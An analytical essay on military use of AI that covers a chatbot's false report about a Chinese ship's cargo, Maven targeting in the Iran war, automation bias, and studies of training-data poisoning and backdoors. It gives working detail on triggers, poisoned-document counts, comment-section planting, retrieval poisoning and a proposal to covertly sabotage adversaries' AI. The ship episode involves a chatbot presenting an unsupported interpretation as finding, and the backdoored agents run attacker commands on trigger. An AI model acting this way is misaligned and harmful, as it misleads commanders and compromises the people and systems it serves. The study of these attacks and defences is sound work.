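Nobody has suggested that the intelligence about the manifest was false, so the first check to fail was the analyst's own. Comparing the chatbot's conclusion with the evidence should have exposed the gap between them. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that the analyst may not have known that the chatbot had added an interpretation. One source told CNN that AI lets people reach bad ideas faster. Veteran intelligence officials also told CNN that AI has increased the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may be more willing to trust it.

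The second use of AI, for formatting, probably did as much damage as the first. Schuler writes that it apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, and readers associate that format with the work that normally goes into it. An analyst who writes such a report by hand has to go back to the evidence to describe each source and decide how much confidence to place in it. Software can fill in the same headings without anyone rechecking the evidence.

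No source has said whether a second person read the report before it went out, as one would expect with such a serious claim. Officials told CNN that different parts of the armed forces and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for verifying what AI produces.

Commanders then treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They had little reason to suspect a chatbot, because the document looked like any other. Sending up aircraft before checking further may have been sensible, since aircraft can turn back and a ship that reaches port may unload. But the check then had to happen while the operation was under way.

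Officials caught the error at the final check because they examined the underlying intelligence as well as the report. CNN did not report what prompted them to do so. If procedure requires such a review before any boarding, the safeguards worked, though very late, but if the review happened only because one officer felt uneasy, the next false report might get through. More false reports may well follow, since one of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

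### What an opponent would have needed

No account of the episode mentions an opponent, so the following is inference about how someone could have caused the same error on purpose.

The easiest method would have been to plant false information in the open sources the chatbot drew on, such as a fake company website linking the ship's customer to nuclear purchases, or a forged port record. Hidden instructions on such a page would count as prompt injection, but a plain false statement might have been enough. None of this would have required access to a classified network. An opponent could also have staged telephone calls that it expected the Americans to intercept, a method much older than AI. Corrupting the model during training would have taken far more preparation.

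The hard part would have been the timing, because an opponent would have had to guess which ship an analyst would ask about, get the chatbot to find the planted page, and hope that commanders chose to use force. Planting stories about dozens of ships would improve the odds but also make discovery more likely. Iran had a plausible motive, because a clash between the United States and China would have drawn American forces away from Iran. Schuler also recalls that, a week before CNN's report, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an actor linked to Iran who was using its Claude models to gather data on the US Navy. That actor was using AI rather than feeding false information to someone else's, but the work required a similar knowledge of ships and public data.

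Deliberate deception would also have been harder to catch than the accident was. When officials went back to the evidence in the spring, it did not support the report. A competent forger would have planted evidence that did, such as a false port record, and the same officials could have checked it and let the boarding go ahead. To catch the forgery, they would have needed a source the opponent had not tampered with, for example photographs of the cargo being loaded.

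### The Maven Smart System and the war with Iran

The analyst's chatbot may have been a general-purpose assistant. The US military also has a system designed for command, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, told the Carnegie Endowment that the programme's first chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, chose computer vision to demonstrate the future of war. The early software identified objects in camera footage.

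The present system displays information from satellites, drones and other sources on a shared map, marks possible targets, and lets staff take each one through the kill chain, the soldiers' term for finding a target, confirming it, choosing a weapon, striking and assessing the damage. A language model can summarise the reports behind a target or answer an officer's questions about them. Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role* reproduces an NPR interview with Manson in which the presenter named Claude as the model inside Maven.

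In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites sources familiar with the operations against Iran who said that tools including Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. The Pentagon has not explained exactly how it used Claude, so it is unclear how many of those targets the software found and how many planners had listed before the war.

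The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compares a team of about 20 people using Maven with the roughly 2,000 who did similar targeting work during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Maven figure comes from army exercises rather than combat, and AI does not explain the whole difference, because networks and ordinary software have also improved since 2003. Even so, any army would find it hard to turn down a saving of this size.

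The saving also reduces the time people spend on each target. Suppose each team had to handle 1,000 targets in a day, with half its members on duty at any time. The team of 2,000 could spend 24 hours of work on each target, and the team of 20 could spend a little over 14 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, because the real staffing in the Iran war is secret and much of the work on a target may happen months earlier. But somebody might have noticed a mistake during some of the hours that Maven saves.

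A small team is also a poor fallback, and the army may struggle to enlarge it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, has called targeting a moribund career field. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he could barely find people for these jobs as early as 2017. This shortage would leave the United States with few people to take over if the software failed, though advocates of Maven could fairly reply that it is also a reason to automate.

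Suppliers are another weak point. American forces used Claude in the attack on Iran despite a government-wide ban, which followed a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses, as CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports. This suggests that armed forces cannot drop a model overnight, even on their own government's orders, though the military might have been able to replace Claude with more time, since the government had announced the ban only the day before the attack began.

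### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. The available evidence points to old data as the cause, though many critics immediately blamed AI. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the school. CNN also reported that the command ignored a warning about the age of the intelligence, according to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026).

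In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame humans for the strike. Shanahan also sees no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. Nobody has shown that Maven or Claude selected the school, so the strike is not a proven AI failure.

Their argument establishes who was responsible, but not whether the software made the mistake more likely. A system that speeds up every step except checking old records will send more unchecked records to the people who approve strikes. Members of Congress have asked whether a human verified the target, and Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an answer.

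### The case for faster decisions

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy. The accompanying memo set the goal of an "AI-first" force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The strategy covers decision support from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and would give about three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every classification level. The Pentagon later reported that more than 1.3 million people had used its chatbot site, GenAI.mil, within five months.

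Hegseth argues that the United States must lead in military AI and that people learn what the technology can do by using it. In his view, rules that delay experiments also put the military at a disadvantage. The Pentagon's rivals, especially China, are adopting AI too, and supporters of the strategy expect the side that understands a battle sooner to win it. A missile launcher may stay in one place for only a few minutes, so a slow check can let it escape and fire on the people the check was meant to protect. Sensors also collect far more data than analysts can read without software.

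Commanders add that they do not intend to hand over the decision to strike to AI. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that they distinguish software that supports the steps leading to a strike from software that controls them. The Pentagon's principles also require AI systems to be traceable and reliable, and staff to exercise appropriate judgement over them.

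This argument is strong for fast-moving targets but does little to justify haste over a cargo ship. At a typical speed of 15 knots, the ship would have travelled 15 nautical miles during an hour's delay, and the aircraft could have followed it. The three senators object that the strategy treats governance requirements as obstacles at a time when errors could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country, but they do not oppose the use of AI in analysis. Shen Yi of Fudan University makes a similar point about putting speed before verification in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026).

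### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Armed forces often answer worries about AI by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve any serious action. People were involved at every stage of the ship episode. An analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, and commanders accepted the analyst's report before other officials rejected it. The officials who found the error had gone back to the evidence, while the commanders appear to have seen only a finished report.

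Experiments show how easily people accept a machine's answer. Defense One (2026) describes research by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton business school into what they call "cognitive surrender". They gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong and let them consult an AI assistant, secretly controlling whether it gave the right answer. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The pattern persisted under time pressure and when people were paid for correct answers.

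An assistant that lowered people's accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong could still be worth having if it was rarely wrong. On these figures, it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. But average accuracy gives every error equal weight, and a commander may care much more about avoiding one mistaken boarding than about getting a hundred reports an hour sooner. People's dependence on the assistant would also help an opponent, who would only need to make it fail at critical moments.

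In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

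The participants in these studies were mostly members of the public, so the results cannot show how often a trained intelligence analyst would make errors. Analysts know their subject and may notice an implausible answer that a member of the public would accept. But they also work to deadlines and see the same tool give good answers day after day, which could make them less careful. Defense One also quotes a concern that AI may discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions, though nobody seems to have measured the size of that effect.

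Combat provides a little evidence about professionals. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after its software classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The soldiers operating the battery could have held their fire, but they had very little time, and waiting could have killed them if the classification had been correct.

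Automation bias may explain why the analyst in 2026 believed the chatbot, but it does not explain the commanders' behaviour well. As far as anyone has reported, they did not know that AI had produced the finding. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work. Experiments in which participants know that their advice comes from a machine do not test this situation, and teaching commanders to be sceptical of AI could have helped only if they had also known that AI was involved.

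A human in the loop is therefore a sufficient safeguard only if that person has access to the original evidence, enough time to read it and the authority to stop the operation. The officials who halted the boarding evidently had all three. Someone who approves a target every few minutes from a summary has the authority to stop the operation but little time or access to the original evidence.

### Safeguards and what they cost

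The quickest remedy would be to label reports that AI helped to write. A line at the top takes seconds to add, and from it commanders would have known about the AI's involvement, which officials discovered only when aircraft were in the air. The label would need to distinguish formatting from analysis, because readers will stop noticing it if almost every report carries it for corrected spelling. A more useful version would identify each conclusion that came from a model and link it to the source, though somebody would still have to spend minutes checking the links. Labels can also lead people to dismiss good reports, as the more distrustful participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment might.

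Independent confirmation protects better, especially against false alarms about rare events. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot always detects it but wrongly flags one harmless ship in 1,000. Among 10,000 ships, the chatbot would raise about ten false alarms and one true one, so most of its alarms would be wrong even though it is right about 99.9% of ships. If a second check cleared nine of every ten wrongly flagged ships and never cleared one carrying the components, about one false alarm would remain for each true one, and half of the confirmed alarms would still be wrong.

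That arithmetic assumes that the two checks fail for different reasons. If the second reviewer reads the same AI summary, or asks another chatbot that searches the same web pages, the improvement may be much smaller. Real confirmation might require a new satellite picture, a call to a port official or an expert who can read the manifest, which could take hours. That delay does little harm when the target is a ship at sea, but a missile launcher may get away. A sensible rule would therefore base the amount of checking on how quickly the target could disappear and how much harm a mistake would do, and would require the most checking before force is used against another nuclear power.

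Training takes time, but almost all of it is spent before a crisis. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of CSET said that soldiers need to understand the limits of AI systems and recognise when they should not delegate a decision. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that the amount of training matters. If people with a little knowledge trust AI too much, a one-hour course could make analysts worse at judging its outputs. Practice with deliberately false outputs might work better, because it would show analysts how convincing a wrong answer can look, but it would take them away from their normal work.

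Acquisition standards would let the military do some of the checking before it adopts a system. The Pentagon could refuse to buy a tool that does not record which documents it used, or that has not passed tests with outdated and contradictory data. This would delay delivery, perhaps by months, but it would add little time to each later decision, and a good record of sources could make checks faster. As with KataGo, good test results would not rule out a weakness that an opponent could find.

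The Pentagon already has guidelines that resemble these proposals, but it has been slow to carry them out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 that 29 of 64 planned measures for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. The GAO also questioned officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it was introduced. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

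Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised. Filling all seven would cost very little by military standards and would not slow decisions in the field. But the new staff could delay projects that fail their tests, and the January strategy is meant to remove such delays.

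## Corrupted data: the 250-document experiment and plans for covert sabotage

As far as anyone knows, no enemy helped cause the chatbot's mistake in the Chinese ship episode. But an enemy could cause such mistakes by corrupting the data that a model depends on.

A language model takes in data at three stages. Its developer first trains it on a huge amount of general text, which is called pretraining. The developer, or a customer such as a defence ministry, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. Finally, the finished model processes web pages, reports or messages whenever somebody uses it.

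An attacker who publishes a web page for developers to collect as training data may wait months before the resulting model enters service, and can't be sure the developers kept the page. Companies and ministries usually hold their fine-tuning data privately, so an attacker needs an insider, a contractor or a break-in to reach it. A false page that a chatbot looks up can mislead its user the same day, but the harm stops when someone removes the page.

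### How the experiment worked

The best-known evidence on pretraining comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which examined how many corrupted documents an attacker would need. The researchers came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre in London.

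The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a token being a word or part of a word. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

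The team designed the poisoned documents to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it directly after pretraining, whereas many behaviours that are more harmful appear only after fine-tuning.

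They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens, where *p* is the probability that a language model gives each token in turn:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p* over all *n* tokens)

If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The team gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably damaged.

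With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The attack failed with 100 documents. Anthropic's charts show that the effect began in the two largest models after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

### Why a fixed number matters more than a fixed share

The attack needed 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

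The table compares what the experiment found with what an attacker would need if the share of corrupted data that worked on the smallest model were also needed for larger ones. The last row is hypothetical.

| Training data | Documents needed if the share must stay at 0.0035% | Documents needed if only the number matters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | About 5,400 | 250 |
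| 10 trillion tokens | About 208,000 | 250, if the pattern continues |

If an attack's success depends only on the number of poisoned documents, and not on their share of the training data, developers can't dilute the poison by collecting more text. Collecting text from more websites also gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The trigger probably helps too, because almost no ordinary document contains "SUDO" in angle brackets, so training on clean text does little to undo the response.

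An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to corrupt more documents as the training data grows, while one who wants to plant a hidden response may not. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger portions of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss grew roughly as *C* × *ε*^*a*, where *ε* is the corrupted share of the training text, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

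### What the experiment left open

The experiment used 250 documents to put backdoors into language models, but it stopped at 13 billion parameters, and the most advanced models are far larger. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models. The trade news site ExecutiveGov therefore overstated the result when it reported that 250 documents can put a backdoor into a model "of any size".

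Gibberish is also one of the least useful things an attacker could plant, because the user notices it at once. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues taught an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. The effect slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive the full process that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

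In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison made up 0.1% of the training text and planted a harmful behaviour, in which the agent would run a command chosen by the attacker.

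The backdoor survived, and its effect depended on the trigger. When the trigger was ordinary text that might occur naturally on the victim's computers, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When it was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, the model did so on 10.5%. The agents almost never misbehaved without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. An ordinary trigger would suit a saboteur, who would need no further contact with the system after planting the poisoned data.

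But 0.1% of this training text was about 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times the number in the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That rate might be enough for a thief, since one success among thousands of users could give access to a network, but a general could not rely on it to make enemy software fail on the morning of an attack.

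The success rate rose with model size. With the ordinary trigger, it went from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the amount of clean data grows too. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of backdoors in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, found no simple trend with size. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked well at most sizes but largely failed on one 8-billion-parameter model, and one that slanted the tone of answers worked at 12 billion but collapsed at 70 billion.

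Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting material into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard this is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from a page, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying these figures gives about a 0.13% chance that a comment aimed at a random page would reach the training data.

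At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents through. Software could automate this, and it would post far fewer than 200,000 comments because most of those pages have no comment section. But Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection might have blocked many of the comments. They also tested only one set of filters, and a large AI company may use stricter ones.

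### Corrupting the data for fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000. Fine-tuning uses fewer examples than pretraining, but this result suggests that a smaller dataset doesn't much reduce the number of poisoned examples an attacker with access would need.

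*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a backdoor that would make a 4-billion-parameter agent misuse its tools. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. These results support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed depends on what the attacker wants to plant, so 250 is not a universal figure.

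If poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model tended to misbehave even without the trigger, so a tester could easily catch it. An attacker who slips examples into a collection without knowing its size could therefore add too many.

A ministry can inspect a few thousand fine-tuning examples much more easily than the whole web. But the examples may come from contractors or from the army's own records, and reviewers may check those less carefully because they trust the source.

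### Material that a model reads in use

An attacker can also corrupt what a model reads without changing the model itself. Many systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and pass them to the model. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack on such a system that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five false documents for each question. The attacker had to choose the question in advance and get the documents into the collection, which is easy if the system searches the open web but hard if it searches a closed archive. An army might still get forged documents into an enemy's closed archive by letting the enemy intercept or capture them.

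Prompt injection also works at this stage. ExecutiveGov describes one demonstration in which ChatGPT leaked personal data from a user's online storage and another in which an attacker took over a smart home system. Researchers choose targets with access to something valuable for such demonstrations. The results prove that the attack is possible, but they can't show how often it would work against a military system whose owner had limited its access.

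Propagandists may already be trying to influence chatbots by publishing in bulk. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite websites linked to the network.

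However, a citation is weak evidence of influence. A chatbot may cite a page to reject its claim, or because a user asked about a subject that few other sites cover. A citation is also weak evidence that the page was in the training data, because a chatbot with a search tool can find a page published that morning. To show that training on the network's pages had changed a model's answers, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without them.

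Graf and colleagues made that kind of comparison on a small scale, with planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised their largest model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, leaving the poisoned model only 2.6 percentage points above a clean one, and it removed more in larger models.

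These results suggest that mass publishing is more likely to affect what a chatbot finds in a search than what it has learned. But the largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, and the web is full of independent writing about Boeing and Airbus. Propaganda might work better for obscure events with few other accounts, and much of what intelligence analysts look up is of this kind.

### The proposal for covert poisoning

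In June 2025 a US Army lawyer, Major Aaron Conti, proposed that the United States secretly poison the military AI of its adversaries. West Point's Lieber Institute published his article, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), which gives his own views, not official policy. He names China and Russia as likely targets but cites no case in which one state has poisoned another's military AI, and no such case appears to be publicly known. He compares the tactic to the sabotage of codes during the Second World War.

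Conti argues that poisoning is cheap for the attacker, while the victim has to spend heavily on checking its data. A corrupted recognition model might fail to identify American vehicles or misread the terrain, and the United States could prepare the sabotage in peacetime. He prefers small distortions that build up over time or a backdoor that stays hidden until needed. An opponent who kept using a damaged system would make more mistakes, and one who stopped trusting it would have to go back to slower human decisions.

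The last two of these aims conflict. A backdoor is useful only while the enemy trusts the model, but the enemy won't lose confidence unless it suspects that something is wrong. Once it does, it can check the data, retrain the model or replace it. The United States would have to choose between a secret weapon for one occasion and a lasting fear of sabotage, which a rumour might be enough to create.

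Conti bases his legal argument mainly on the covert action provisions of Title 50 of the United States Code. They allow the government to influence military conditions abroad without acknowledging its role if the president approves the operation in a formal finding and Congress is notified. A Pentagon manual also lets military intelligence units exploit foreign military technology under proper authority. Conti concludes that this includes poisoning, though the manual doesn't mention it. He compares the work to special forces' secret preparations for an operation, and cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden as a precedent for military support to a covert action.

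Conti also proposes following the principles of the law of armed conflict, although he doesn't consider them binding in peacetime. Distinction would limit poisoning to military systems. Proportionality would rule out operations likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and necessity would require a concrete advantage. To limit accidents, he would design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

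This shows how an American president might authorise poisoning under American law. The article does not discuss whether secretly altering another country's weapons in peacetime would violate that country's sovereignty. The proportionality test is also hard to apply. A planner who approves an air strike can estimate who is near the target, but someone who poisons a model years before a war doesn't know where the enemy will use it or how often it will have been retrained.

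The most serious objection to poisoning an enemy's data is that it could harm civilians. Poisoned public data could end up in models used by hospitals and companies, including American ones, as well as in the enemy's. Poisoning a closed military dataset would avoid most of that, but an enemy weapon that can no longer recognise an American tank may hit a bus instead. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that poisoning meant only to fool a targeting system could cause economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation.

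Conti concedes that an adversary could blame the United States if a corrupted system killed civilians. It could do so even if its own software was at fault, and any evidence of American tampering would make the accusation hard to refute. During a crisis, a government that found a backdoor in one system might also distrust its warning sensors, even if nobody had tampered with them.

Retaliation is another risk, because other states can use the same methods. Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its armed forces rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He recommends preparing both attacks and defences. American restraint would not remove the threat, since other states may be developing these attacks anyway. But the stronger objection to preparing attacks is that a country with so much exposed data has a lot to lose if poisoning becomes normal.

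The plan also depends on access that the United States may not be able to get. The 250-document experiment is little evidence that it could, because the attacker in that experiment only had to place text on the open web. China's army presumably doesn't train its vehicle-recognition systems on comments from public websites. Public picture collections are easier to reach. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of one large collection for about $60. A military developer might start from a model trained on such pictures, but the attacker would not know whether the poisoned pictures still had any effect after the military's own training.

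Conti therefore regards recruiting an engineer inside the adversary's programme as the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest. To show that recruitment is possible, he notes that over 90% of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay after graduating. This figure weakens his case, because people who stay in America aren't working in Chinese military laboratories. If an agency did recruit such an engineer, it might prefer to have them steal plans or report on the system's weaknesses, because tampering with data adds to the risk of discovery.

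The United States also couldn't easily test the result. Hu and colleagues could run their finished models thousands of times, but a saboteur would have to hope that the enemy hadn't changed its data or supplier. Commanders could treat a successful backdoor as a bonus, but a war plan that depended on it would be reckless.

### Defending the data

Most other defences depend on a record of where each item of data came from, when it was collected and who has changed it since. According to ExecutiveGov, 2025 guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends verifying the origin of data during collection and checking its quality. Developers can also store a digital fingerprint of each file, so they can tell if someone replaces it later. If they discover a poisoned source, they can use good records to identify which models to retrain. But records can't show that a trusted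 source told the truth, and they would not have exposed the tanks with red stars in the Modern War Institute's example, because the photographs were genuine.

Filtering removes suspicious material before training. If an attacker needs 250 documents to get through and a filter catches 99%, the attacker has to plant 25,000. That is more work and easier to notice, but still possible with automated software. Hu and colleagues' strongest attack, which used about 500,000 documents, would need 50 million. Filtering may therefore protect better against harmful behaviour than against gibberish, if harmful behaviour requires more poisoned documents. This calculation assumes the filter catches each document independently, but an attacker who finds wording that gets through can reuse it.

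Poison written as normal prose is hard to filter. Hu and colleagues planted behaviour more effectively with documents that described it as a fact than with examples of it in conversation. When Graf and colleagues used software to rewrite web text before training, as some developers do, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. They also suggest giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous comments, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text added later.

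A developer can also search a finished model for triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious phrases, and checks whether they change the model's internal behaviour and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

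Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. But the scanner needs the model's files, so a ministry that rents a model through an online service can't run it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and a saboteur may want more varied responses, such as slightly worse advice about one country. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, a trigger with no fixed wording. Only one of 512 random samples from that model was related to it.

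Because no search is complete, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent tries to do before it does it. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to run the harmful command, and its owner can limit its permissions or require human approval. *SilentCall* reports a set of checks that caught every attack in its test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless cases. At that rate, an agent that performs a million harmless actions a day would set off 17,300 false alarms, too many for people to investigate one by one. Such checks also do little when a decision-support system's only output is a misleading summary, because there is no forbidden action to block.

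For the most serious decisions, an army could use a model trained only on data it controls. This is realistic for a program that recognises a few types of vehicle. It is much harder for a language model, which needs more text than any ministry owns, and training it on less text or older text would make it less capable. A compromise is to fine-tune a general model on controlled data and let it search only approved archives. This protects fine-tuning and search, but not pretraining.

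Armed forces would lose useful information if they excluded open sources altogether. Homeland Security Newswire explains that decision-support systems generally become more useful as they take in more data, which encourages armed forces to combine secret intelligence with commercial and public information. For example, a satellite picture may show a ship in port, while a public shipping register identifies its owner. But each added source gives an opponent another place to plant false information, and planting it in a public source doesn't require a spy.

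Mixing public and secret sources also makes false information harder to recognise. If a system combines an intercepted message with a forged web page in a secret report, readers may assume that all of it came from protected sources. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo drew on both kinds of source. A label on an AI-written report could also flag any conclusion that would change if the public material were removed. If commanders refused to act on such conclusions alone, an opponent who could only publish on the web would find it much harder to trigger a military operation.

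## Attacks on computing sites: the strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, 2026

An opponent who cannot corrupt a model's data may still be able to destroy the computers that run it. Many companies and governments rent these computers from a cloud provider, which keeps them in large buildings called data centres. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*, this was probably the first publicly confirmed combat damage to a data centre run by a big American cloud company.

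### From the first strikes to permanent loss

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone struck close to a site in Bahrain. AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. According to The Stack, the company took nearly 36 hours to confirm that drones were responsible. AWS then reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

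The damage to the servers may have been modest. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* relays Business Insider's account of an internal AWS document about the worst-hit building. The strike disabled 14 racks of servers and affected five more, whereas a large data centre can hold thousands. Water also entered the building and the cooling failed. The document describes an indirect hit and a small fire at the second building, although AWS said publicly that drones had struck both directly.

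*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app stopped working, and the bank blamed a regional IT disruption without naming AWS.

In Bahrain, the interior ministry reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack on 1 April. It did not name the company, but a source told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) adds that the strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that manages AWS systems there. AWS later confirmed that further disruption in April had taken all its Bahrain services offline.

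On 15 September AWS announced that some of its customers' data was permanently lost. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that the loss includes all data stored only in Bahrain and all data stored only in one of the three parts of the UAE service. AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

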